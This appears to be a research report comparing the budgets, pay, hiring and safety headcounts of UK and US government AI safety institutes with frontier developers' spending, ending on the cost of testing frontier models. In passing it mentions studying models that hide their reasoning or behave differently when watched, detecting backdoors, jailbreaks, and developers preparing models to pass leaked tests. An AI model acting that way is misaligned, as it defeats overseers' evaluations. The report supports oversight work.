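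How long the budgets would last depends on the period and the kind of spending counted. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $2.1 million an hour, a rate at which the US center's budget would have lasted nearly 5 hours and the UK institute's about 43 hours. If a quarter to 60 percent of the third-quarter bill was for development, the US center's budget would cover roughly four to nine hours of development spending, and the UK institute's between one and a half and three and a half days. At OpenAI's planned rate for 2026, which includes serving customers, the US center's budget would last an hour and three-quarters and the UK institute's about 16 hours.

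All of these figures compare an institute's whole budget, including salaries, with a developer's computing costs alone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's total operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion. At that rate, the American budget would cover about an hour and a quarter of Anthropic's expenses, and the British one about 11 hours. This compares whole organisations, but the $17.5 billion also includes sales staff, $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations, and much else unrelated to making models.

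The table shows how many times larger each developer figure is than each institute's budget. The budgets are £66 million a year, converted at $1.34 to the pound and excluding October's increase, and $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year.

| Developer spending | Amount | Multiple of UK institute's budget | Multiple of US center's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costliest known final run, to July 2026 | $400–800 million | 4.5–9 | 40–80 |
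| OpenAI, all final runs, 2026 | $1.25–3 billion | 14–34 | 125–300 |
| Anthropic, development compute, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 46 | 410 |
| Anthropic, development compute, 2026 | $7–17 billion | 80–190 | 700–1,700 |
| OpenAI, development compute, 2026 | $12.5–30 billion | 140–340 | 1,250–3,000 |
| Anthropic, total compute spending, 2026 | About $29 billion | 330 | 2,900 |
| OpenAI, total compute spending, 2026 | About $50 billion | 560 | 5,000 |
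| Five largest developers, total compute spending, 2026 | About $175 billion | 2,000 | 17,500 |

In the first row, the lower amount comes from the hardware method and is in 2023 dollars, and the higher amount doubles it to approximate rental prices. The second row assumes that final runs still take a tenth of OpenAI's development compute, which nobody has checked since 2024. The 2025 row compares a developer's spending in one year with budgets for the next. This mismatch probably matters little for Britain, which had promised to hold its institute's funding steady.

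The last row is the roughest estimate. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division together were using about 3.5 times as much computing capacity as OpenAI alone in December 2025. The $175 billion figure assumes that this ratio held in 2026 and that all five pay the same as OpenAI per unit of capacity. The same method gives $34 billion for Anthropic in 2026, not far above the $29 billion that its accounts suggest, so it is at least plausible. It may overstate Google's costs, since Google makes its own chips. The capacity estimate for Google DeepMind is also very uncertain, ranging from the equivalent of 1.0 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

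Development compute is the fairest of these measures. The British institute's budget is between 1/80 and 1/340 of a single leading developer's spending on it in 2026, and the American institute's is between 1/700 and 1/3,000. The ranges are wide mostly because the two companies have not published how their compute spending is split between development and serving customers.

### The ratios in 2028

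In 2023, when Britain and the United States created their institutes, Anthropic's yearly computing bill was about five times the UK institute's current budget. It is now about 330 times that budget. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

The institutes' budgets have hardly changed by comparison, so the best estimate of their recent growth rate is about zero. The British budget may rise to £106 million ($142 million) a year, if the extra money covers three years, and the American one may rise to the requested $28 million.

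The record cost of a single final training run has roughly doubled each year. OpenAI's spending on development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to perhaps $25 billion in 2026, or about 2.2-fold a year, if half of the planned $50 billion goes to development. It grew more slowly than the total because the share spent on customers rose. The table extends each trend to 2028 and gives the developer's spending that year as a multiple of each institute's budget.

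| Developer spending and yearly growth | UK institute, flat at £66 million | UK institute at £106 million | US center, flat at $10 million | US center at $28 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costliest final run, 2-fold | 18–36 | 11–23 | 160–320 | 57–114 |
| OpenAI's development compute, 2.2-fold | 1,400 | 880 | 12,500 | 4,500 |
| Anthropic's total compute spending, 3-fold | 2,900 | 1,800 | 26,000 | 9,300 |
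| Anthropic's total compute spending, 4-fold | 5,200 | 3,300 | 46,000 | 17,000 |

If a developer's spending triples each year, raising an institute's budget from £66 million to £106 million offsets about five months of that growth, and raising one from $10 million to $28 million offsets about eleven months. If the developer's spending quadruples each year, the first increase offsets about four months of growth and the second about nine.

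The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast. Anthropic would have to spend more than $460 billion on computing in 2028, over half of what it has so far committed to spend over two decades. OpenAI's plans point to slower growth. It expects its data center capacity to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and Epoch AI calculates that 12 gigawatts would mean 2.5-fold annual growth. But a shortage of money probably won't stop the expansion soon. In a study of Anthropic's financing, Epoch AI found that large investors seem willing to lend against Anthropic's long-term payment commitments, as long as its suppliers share the risk.

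As computing prices fall, a flat budget buys more testing each year, but the ratios stay the same because both sides benefit. At the rate Cottier and colleagues used for depreciation, a dollar spent on chips buys about 38 percent more computing than a year earlier, although Anthropic's short-term contracts show that a buyer in a hurry can pay well above the going rate. Salaries, a large part of an institute's spending, do not fall in the same way.

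If OpenAI's development compute grows 2.2-fold a year, the UK institute would need a budget of about £330 million in 2028 just to keep its present ratio to that compute, and the US center would need about $50 million.

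## Can a safety institute hire the people it needs?

A bigger budget helps a safety institute only if it can hire people who understand frontier models, and the developers want the same people. The UK institute pays technical staff at most £145,000 a year (about $194,000), and the ordinary US federal pay scale has almost the same maximum, $195,200. Anthropic's average cost per employee is about $1.3 million a year, most of it in stock. Even so, the UK institute has hired people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It probably loses some recruits because of low pay, but vetting rules may exclude more people from its most sensitive work than the salary does.

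### What governments pay technical staff

The UK institute pays well by public-sector standards. It does this by keeping technical posts outside the government's standard pay framework for digital jobs and adding a "technical allowance" to a much lower base salary. The allowance is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. The pay bands below come from the institute's advert *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which closed in September 2026. The last column includes the employer's pension contribution, which is 28.97 percent of base salary, and uses an exchange rate of $1.34 to the pound.

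| Level | Salary | Base salary within it | Salary plus employer pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | $103,000–$116,000 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | $132,000–$146,000 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | $165,000–$178,000 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | $196,000–$210,000 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | $223,000 |

The top salary has been £145,000 since at least April 2025, when Jobijoba's *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, a repost of an earlier institute advert, listed that figure. Since then, the institute has raised the base salary within that total by £5,835 and cut the allowance by the same amount. A level 7 researcher gained about £1,700 a year in pension contributions but no extra take-home pay.

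Comparisons with developers tend to use the £145,000 figure, but many recruits will earn far less. In its June 2026 advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the AI Security Institute sought people to study whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently when watched. It asked scientists for hands-on research experience with large language models and expected to hire at level 4, or possibly level 5 for exceptional candidates. For that sort of safety research, £85,000 to £95,000 is the better figure to compare with developers' pay.

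The UK safety institute still pays generously compared with other public research bodies. In the same month, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a security researcher on a two-year contract. The safety institute's lowest technical band starts about a quarter above the top of that range.

Most US federal office workers are on a pay scale called the General Schedule. IFP's cost model uses $195,200, the highest salary on that scale in Washington in 2025, as the midpoint for technical staff, so a good part of the team would have to earn more than the scale permits. IFP names two ways to pay more. One is a separate scale for senior-level and scientific posts, which went up to about $226,000 in 2025, only 16 percent higher. The other is the "excepted service", a category of federal jobs outside the normal competitive hiring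 rules.

### What developers pay

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per person per month, according to a report on the company's updated prospectus (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). At that rate, it would spend about $1.28 million per person in a year. The total includes wages, bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and stock, according to a Chinese-language summary of a Business Insider story (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*).

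Stock accounted for $1.07 billion of it (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses*, 2026). The remaining $630 million or so, divided among 5,300 people, is roughly $475,000 each at an annual rate.

Both averages are somewhat too low because they divide a whole quarter's spending by the number of employees on its last day. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If it grew at a steady rate after that, it had about 4,700 on average during the quarter, and the true cost per employee was about 13 percent higher.

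At the end of September, Anthropic had also promised its staff $32.3 billion in stock awards that it had not yet recorded as an expense, about $6.1 million per employee. If it records them evenly over four years, a common period for such awards, its yearly stock expense will be nearly double the third-quarter rate. Employees who leave usually forfeit shares they have not yet earned. A researcher who moves from Anthropic to a government institute may therefore give up several million dollars on top of the difference in salary, which makes developers' current employees much harder to hire than people who never joined a developer.

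These averages don't show what a safety researcher would be offered, because they include sales staff and lawyers as well as engineers, and a few very large awards can raise them. Kabir describes total pay in seven figures for top AI specialists at companies such as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised a senior safety post, head of preparedness, at $555,000 plus stock. A researcher who doesn't run a team would presumably get less cash. OpenAI has not published accounts like Anthropic's, so outsiders can't calculate its average stock award the same way.

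Without stock, Anthropic's average employee costs 3.4 times as much as a UK institute researcher in the middle of level 4 (salary plus pension) and about twice as much as one at level 7. With stock, the multiples are about nine and six. The multiples without stock should matter more to a candidate who doubts that the shares will keep their value.

### How many people $10 million buys

The US center's $10 million would pay for 28 people at IFP's all-in cost of $350,000 each, with almost nothing left for computing. With IFP's allowances for computing, contracts and other overheads, it would pay for about 22. Higher pay would quickly reduce the number.

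| Cost per person per year | Basis | People for $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $350,000 | Top of the ordinary federal scale, times 1.8 | 28 |
| $406,000 | Top of the senior scientific scale, times 1.8 | 24 |
| $475,000 | Anthropic's average without stock | 21 |
| $1.28 million | Anthropic's average with stock | 7 |

The federal rows include overheads such as running the laboratories, while the Anthropic rows cover only pay, benefits and payroll taxes. Seven people is therefore an overestimate, because it leaves out the cost of their workspace. The second row probably errs in the other direction, because building costs do not rise with pay.

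A government also has no shares to give, so an institute would have to pay entirely in cash, whereas Anthropic can cover most of its staff bill by diluting its shareholders. The UK institute's entire $89 million budget would employ about 69 people at $1.28 million each, fewer than its current technical staff, with nothing left for computing or grants.

Britain could afford to match frontier developers' pay if it matched only the cash. Paying 100 technical staff $475,000 each would cost about £35 million a year, a little over half of the institute's £66 million budget. Their salaries and pensions now cost at most £17 million, the total if all of them were at level 7. Matching cash pay for only ten specialists whom the institute could not otherwise hire would add about £2 million a year, or 3 percent of the budget. The institute already pays its senior leaders more than the £145,000 limit,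 so there is a precedent for making an exception for a few researchers.

### Is pay what limits hiring?

The public evidence tends to make hiring look easier than it is, because people who accepted a government salary are easier to find than those who refused one. The New York Times reports that the UK institute finds recruiting a challenge, but also that many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Both can be true, since a team of a hundred or so may be able to find enough people willing to take a very large pay cut, while a team several times that size may not.

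Some of those who took the pay cut were senior. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute listed Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, as chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, as chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving explains why he took his first government job after ten years in the field, under a heading that describes coordination as "important and under-resourced". The institute's other technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

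The AI Security Institute attracts recruits partly through its mission and partly through the access it offers. Recruits get freedom from product pressure, ample computing and several companies' models before release. They can also work with reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers, from more than one developer, while a safety researcher inside a company would normally see only that company's. This advantage in recruiting is fragile because the developers provide the access and most institutes cannot compel them to continue.

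Retention is harder to judge. By November 2026 the AI Security Institute was describing Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an earlier recruit, as a former research director. That doesn't show that a developer outbid the government, since researchers also leave for universities or because a fixed term ends. In an undated advert, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, the institute asks recruits to stay for at least 24 months, which suggests that it plans around short stays. High pay doesn't guarantee a long stay either. A researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left after a year, according to Kabir.

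In November, the UK institute's careers page listed no open technical research posts, only a job looking after workplace technology. This suggests that unfilled posts were not holding the institute back, but it may hire in rounds, or it may have paused hiring while the government breaks up its parent department. Vacancy and turnover rates would be much better evidence, but neither the British nor the American government appears to publish them for its institute.

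The pay bands are weak evidence that money is not the main limit on hiring. An employer that couldn't fill a safety research post at £90,000, and had permission to pay £145,000, would presumably offer more than level 4. The frozen ceiling is more ambiguous, since it could mean that enough good people were applying or that the Treasury would not allow higher pay.

Instability is probably a bigger obstacle to hiring than pay for the US center. Its small team has changed directors several times in one year and its funding for next year is not settled, so moving there is risky at any salary. Congress may also limit its hiring directly. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would put the center into law and cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte,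 the Republican who wrote the bill, proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right number.

The cap's effect depends on the center's budget. The bill authorizes $20 million a year, enough for 57 people at $350,000 each if the center bought nothing else. Any cap above 57 would therefore have no effect. At $100 million a year, which Obernolte also proposed and withdrew, the center could afford about 285 people, and a low cap would be the main limit on its size.

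### Vetting and residency

Security vetting can rule out candidates whatever the salary. The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsors visas, and not every post needs vetting. The biological models job needs two levels of vetting. For the lower level, Security Clearance, candidates should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years, although the institute's general guidance gives a minimum of only two. The higher level, Developed Vetting, usually requires about ten years of residence.

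For that job, the institute wants somebody who has worked directly with models that design proteins or predict their structure, who can write solid code, and who knows enough biology to tell whether a computer result would hold up in a laboratory. Few people fit that description. The residency rule excludes most of those who have spent their careers in San Francisco or Boston, and the requirement to be in the London office three days a week excludes others. Raising the salary to £350,000 would attract more applicants from those who remain, but it would not increase the number who qualify.

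Developers can hire the same person from any country and have them start work once a visa comes through. This difference will hurt institutes most in biology, chemistry and cyber security, where they need classified knowledge and where governments had the strongest reasons to do their own testing. Work on alignment or on a model's reasoning often doesn't require classified material, so institutes can recruit for it much more widely.

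### Ways to get more expertise

Secondments avoid some of these problems. Staff on loan from an intelligence agency or defence laboratory are likely to have clearance already, and the UK institute takes secondees as well as direct employees. But IFP thinks such loans could not staff even a minimal US center. The lending agency also loses the person, so the government as a whole gains no expertise unless that person's skills were being wasted.

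Fellowships could bring in people from outside government. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a nonprofit foundation to help NIST run large fellowship programmes funded by philanthropists and industry. Members have introduced it in two successive Congresses, but neither passed it. If developers funded the fellowships, their money would pay people who test their models, so philanthropic funding would be safer, at least for fellows involved in evaluations.

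Contracts and grants let an institute pay market rates without changing civil service pay scales. IFP keeps its staffing estimates low for two research problems, detecting hidden backdoors in models and testing models' resistance to attack, because outside researchers can do much of that work. It also expects the center to need most of its engineers early, while it builds its tests, and fewer later, which suits people who will come for two years. But an institute still needs strong researchers of its own to judge whether the contractors' work is good.

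Higher pay is worthwhile mainly for a few posts. Raising everyone's salary would give most of the extra money to people who have already accepted the lower pay, although it might keep some of them longer. The institute would do better to offer more to a specialist it wants to lead a new team but has failed to hire at £145,000.

### When testers and developers swap staff

Hiring from developers gives an institute knowledge it may not be able to get any other way, since the companies share little about how they train their leading models. It also means that staff may judge their former employers. Some of the UK institute's technical staff used to work for the leading developers, and its researchers may review a developer's risk assessment before the company decides whether to deploy a model. A reviewer who still owned shares in that developer would have a direct financial interest in the result.

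The incentive is probably stronger for people moving from the institute to a developer. A level 4 researcher could earn several times their current total pay at Anthropic, and someone who hopes to join a company might hesitate to write a damaging report about it. Researchers who leave would also take detailed knowledge of the government's unpublished tests, which a developer could use to prepare a model to pass them.

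Britain debated a related case in September 2026. Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk science. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards. Five days after taking the job, Clifford announced he was stepping down from ARIA. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford said he did not want the new role to distract from the agency's work. ARIA does not test models, and holding two posts at once is a clearer conflict than moving from one to the other. Still, MPs did not accept a department's private assurance that it had dealt with the problem.

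An institute's simplest protection is to make new staff sell their shares in developers and keep them off their former employer's models for a year or two. In a small team, this may exclude the only person who understands a company's systems. A ban on joining a developer straight after leaving would protect the unpublished tests, but it would also put off candidates who expect to return to industry, especially if they had to wait a year after a two-year job.

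## How many people work on safety inside the developers?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta do not say how many people they employ on safety. Outsiders' counts for OpenAI range from 15 to about 200, mostly because they include different jobs. In March 2026, one journalist counted about 373 safety staff at four companies, or 3.4 percent of their employees. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, about half the size of OpenAI's safety workforce on the broadest count but larger than any single developer's team on the narrowest.

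### What the companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has made the most direct attempt to get figures from the developers. It surveys them for its twice-yearly report card, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asks each company to name any team that works mainly on technical safety research, such as dangerous-capability tests, alignment evaluations or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and to give the approximate number of full-time technical staff, counting each person only once.

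Few companies disclose how many people work on safety. For the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 *AI Safety Index*, xAI (now SpaceX's AI unit) reported three "AI safety engineers" and one person on product safety. OpenAI said it had multiple teams but gave no number. The Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu, said the information was confidential.

Five months later, in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the positions had partly reversed. Z.ai reported 20 to 30 people, while xAI and Google DeepMind appear to have left the question blank. OpenAI and Anthropic listed teams without numbers.

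In the 2026 edition, OpenAI named eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four areas of work "and more", and Meta named two teams. None of the three gave a headcount, and Google DeepMind again seems to have left the question blank. xAI did not return the survey, and the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. Of the five big American developers, only xAI has ever given the nonprofit a number, which is now well over a year old.

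A developer that doesn't disclose the size of its safety team doesn't necessarily have a small one. It may not want competitors to know how many specialists it has or where they work. But anyone comparing an institute with these teams has to rely on outsiders' estimates.

### Two counts from outside

The more detailed estimate is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a 2025 online post that lists about 70 organisations doing technical safety research. Its author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made a self-described intuitive guess. The resulting estimates are 40 full-time technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta.

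These figures are probably too low. One reader said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author's estimates for past years had risen with each revision, and inferred that the current ones might be 50 to 100 percent too low. The author answered that the new version covered more organisations and used a different model of how they grow, which would explain some of the rise, but accepted that the developers' teams might be larger than listed.

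The UK institute publishes its own staff count, which allows a rough check of the post's figures. The post lists 50 technical staff there in 2025, and by mid-2026 the institute reported more than 100. Some of that difference must be growth. If all of it were undercounting, and the post undercounted the companies by the same proportion, Anthropic would have had about 80 people, Google DeepMind 60 and OpenAI 30.

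The other count comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who calls it "a rough estimate" in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, Olson found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat also gives about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, but doesn't make clear whether those numbers are Olson's. If they are, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them.

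| Company | Safety staff | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40, perhaps up to 80 | 2025 | Estimated |
| OpenAI | 15 on a narrow count | 2025 | Estimated |
| OpenAI | About 200 on a broad count | Early 2026 | Estimated |
| Google DeepMind | 30 to 40 or more, perhaps up to 60 | 2025 | Estimated |
| Meta | 5 | 2025 | Estimated |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 4 | July 2025 | Disclosed |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Unknown; 2 or 3 in press reports | Early 2026 | Estimated |

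Meta's figure is the least informative. It covers a group that Meta set up in 2025, and the company has since named two teams, one for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment, and one for AI security.

### Fifteen people or two hundred?

OpenAI's two figures differ by a factor of 13. Most of the gap must come from differences in who was counted as safety staff. The figures are several months apart and the company was growing fast, but its safety staff is unlikely to have multiplied by 13 in that time.

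The narrow count covers people who work full-time on advancing technical safety research. Even for that group, 15 looks too low by 2026, since it would leave OpenAI with fewer than two people for each of the eight subteams and projects it listed. The broad count looks too high. Mentat notes that Olson's definition of a safety role is unclear, and that alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, content enforcement and policy are different jobs. OpenAI's in-house safety staff probably number somewhere between the two figures, but no published source shows where.

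Several groups can move a count up or down:

- Policy and governance staff. The 2025 post lists these separately and gives OpenAI another 10, which would raise its total from 15 to 25.
- Abuse enforcement, meaning the people who find and ban users running scams or seeking weapons advice. This work grows with the number of customers, so a company with a popular chatbot may need a large team that has little to do with testing new models.
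- Security. Engineers who stop thieves from copying a model's weights reduce a serious risk, but they do similar work at any technology company. Meta nonetheless included its AI security team when the nonprofit asked about safety research.
- Engineers who build safeguards into products. Z.ai's figure fell from 20–30 to "10+" between the two latest surveys, but the first answer covered three teams, including the one that does general post-training (the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves), and the second covered only a Safety Center. The company may not have lost a single safety engineer.

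People who split their time are even harder to classify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a company's engineers each spend 5 percent of their time on safeguards. Together they do the work of 50 full-time people, over three times OpenAI's narrow count, but a tally of people whose main job is safety would include none of them. The 2025 post lists this as a weakness of its method. Even small teams can be hard to divide by type of work. xAI's three safety engineers did both long-term research and routine work such as stopping jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

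Some research also serves two purposes. Researchers can use interpretability to detect deception, for example, but also to make a model perform better.

### Safety staff as a share of the workforce

Olson's 373 people were 3.4 percent of a combined workforce of more than 11,000, but the share varied a good deal between companies. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. Mentat describes this as nearly doubling its staff, so OpenAI probably had a little over 4,000 employees in March. About 200 safety staff would have been just under 5 percent of them, and 15 would have been less than half a percent. If Olson's total includes the 200, the other three companies averaged about 2.5 percent.

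With 8,000 employees at the end of the year, OpenAI would need nearly 400 safety staff to keep the same share. If it hired no more safety staff and none left, the share would fall to 2.5 percent.

Anthropic's total headcount is as uncertain as the size of its safety team. Intelligibberish put the company at about 1,500 employees in March 2026, but Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* gives roughly 5,000 for June. The lower figure was almost certainly out of date, since steady growth between Anthropic's published totals for the end of 2024 and September 2026 would give more than 3,000 in March. Using the lower figure would at least double the apparent share of safety staff.

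Assuming the same steady growth, Anthropic had about 2,000 employees in September 2025. The narrow estimate of 40 safety staff is 2 percent of that workforce, and the doubled estimate is 4 percent. Anthropic has hired thousands of people since then, and the share now working on safety is unknown. Dividing the 2025 estimate by the 2026 workforce gives less than 1 percent, but this assumes that none of the new employees work on safety.

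### Are institutes closer to developers in people than in money?

The narrow and broad counts each need a matching figure for the institutes. The 2025 post is useful because one person applied the same method to companies and governments. In the table, the US center's 2026 headcount range is an estimate based on its budget of $10 million to $15 million, with a few support staff subtracted.

| Count | Developers | UK institute | US center |
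|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 2025 | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5 | 50 | None (10 listed under governance) |
| Broad, 2026 | OpenAI about 200; four companies together about 373 | More than 100 | About 19–30, estimated |

On the narrow count, the UK institute had more technical safety staff than any other organisation on the list, and more than half as many as the four developers combined. The US center's count of zero is misleading because all ten of its people were classed as governance staff, although the center tests models.

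On the broad count of safety staff, the UK institute has about half as many people as OpenAI and a little over a quarter as many as the four companies together. The US center has between a tenth and a seventh as many as OpenAI. The gaps in money are far wider. OpenAI's development compute in 2026 will cost roughly 140 to 340 times the UK institute's budget. It will cost 1,250 to 3,000 times the US center's budget if that budget is $10 million, or about 830 to 2,000 times if it is $15 million.

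The institutes are much closer to the developers in headcount than in spending, partly because the two comparisons cover different things. The headcounts compare an institute with the developer's staff who do similar work, while the spending figures compare its budget with the cost of developing models, most of which is unrelated to safety. OpenAI as a whole had roughly 35 times as many employees as the UK institute in early 2026.

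Estimating what developers spend on safety staff brings the two measures closer together. If the 373 people cost as much on average as Anthropic's employees did in the third quarter of 2026 (about $1.28 million a year each, including stock), the four companies would spend about $480 million a year on them. That is five to six times the UK institute's whole budget (£66 million, at $1.34 to the pound), rather than hundreds of times. The estimate is crude because Google and xAI may pay differently, and safety researchers may earn more or less than the average employee.

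It also leaves out computing, which could change the answer again. If OpenAI gave safety work 1 percent of its development compute in 2026, that compute would be worth $125 million to $300 million, more than the UK institute's total spending. A safety researcher at a developer may be able to run experiments that a researcher at an institute can't afford, even if their teams are the same size.

Each company's safety team deals mainly with its own models, while the UK institute has to divide its staff among several developers. Some of those staff make grants, build public tools or study alignment instead of testing. If half of the institute's 100 technical staff tested models from five developers, each developer would get ten people. But an institute can use the same tests on every developer's models, while five companies may each build their own.

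Headcount may also become a poorer measure of safety work at both the government institutes and the developers. OpenAI lists "Automating Alignment" among its projects, and if AI systems come to do much of the research, a small team with a lot of computing power could do more than a large team with little.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing

The best-known commitment of computing power to safety did not last, which suggests that others may not either. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

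In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing it had in 2023, not of whatever it acquired later. Even if it had kept the promise, that amount would quickly have become a smaller share of its total computing. If the total tripled each year after 2023, as OpenAI's compute spending has done recently, the promised amount would be less than 1 percent of it by 2026.

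No comparable figure is available for what any of the five developers now gives its safety teams. In its survey answers, OpenAI pointed to a $25 billion commitment by its nonprofit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, for health research and "AI resilience". The foundation said in March 2026 that it would invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. That $1 billion is about 11 times the UK institute's annual budget, but it includes the health work and is not a budget for OpenAI's own safety staff.

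Safety teams can also shrink quickly. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, estimates that 14 of OpenAI's roughly 30 safety researchers left during 2024. That would have left about 16, close to the 15 in the 2025 post, though both figures may come from the same reports. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February 2026. Sharma wrote of "constant pressures to set aside what matters most" in a departure letter quoted by Intelligibberish.

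A departure doesn't always reduce safety research overall. Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work, and others have joined independent groups or governments. But a company that loses half a team loses people who know how its models were built and where earlier tests failed. A government that relied on developers' in-house teams for most of the checking would be exposed to reorganisations it could not predict or prevent. Its own institutes can be disrupted too, as the turnover of directors at the US center shows.

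### What the White House accord requires

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration agreed on them (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

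| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | An auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum company standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) |

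The commitments set no minimum size or budget for the safety team. A company could apparently meet the first commitment by renaming an existing group or appointing two or three people. The four people xAI reported in July 2025 would have been enough. This part of the accord may change very little for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already have several safety teams. It matters more for SpaceX, if its AI unit really has almost nobody doing this work.

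The auditors could make a bigger difference, because they would bring in people from outside the company. But Stan notes that they have no deadline, and the companies will choose and presumably pay them. There may also be too few qualified people. The 2025 post lists 31 technical staff at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, two independent organisations that specialise in testing advanced models. Six very large companies seeking auditors in the same month could hire many of these specialists, or turn to accounting and consulting firms with less expertise. Safety institutes recruit from the same small group, so the accord could make their hiring harder while increasing outside scrutiny overall.

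A small addition to the accord would help settle how large the in-house safety teams are. Each company could tell its auditor how many full-time staff work on alignment, dangerous-capability testing and safeguards, and the auditor could publish the numbers under common definitions. Outsiders would then no longer have to guess from LinkedIn profiles.

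## What does it cost to test one frontier model well?

On plausible assumptions, an institute would spend about $1.2 million to build a set of 50 long, hard tasks, and then $240,000 to $510,000 each time it tested a new model. A laboratory study of whether the model helps novices do something dangerous could add about $1 million. Evaluators seldom publish what their tests cost, so these estimates combine assumed prices with published facts about how testing works. Building the tasks is nearly all human labour, but computing could be more than half the cost of testing each model.

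### Designing tasks and timing people

Each task needs instructions, a computer environment for the model to work in and a reliable way to score the result. Staff time is the main cost. Tasks also go out of date, because a test that every new model passes cannot show which model is more capable. METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Most of the tasks behind METR's original measurements had taken people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 Progress Report*.

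A set can also have too few tasks at the difficulty that matters. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's first set, although the best models of 2025 were improving in that range. With so few tasks, one or two faulty ones can noticeably change a model's result.

Evaluators also need to know how hard each task is for people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then uses those times to fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

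In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November 2026 that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Testing at that level requires a lot of human work. Suppose an institute wants 50 tasks of 27 hours each, has three skilled people attempt every task and pays them $100 an hour:

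50 tasks × 27 hours × 3 people × $100 = $405,000

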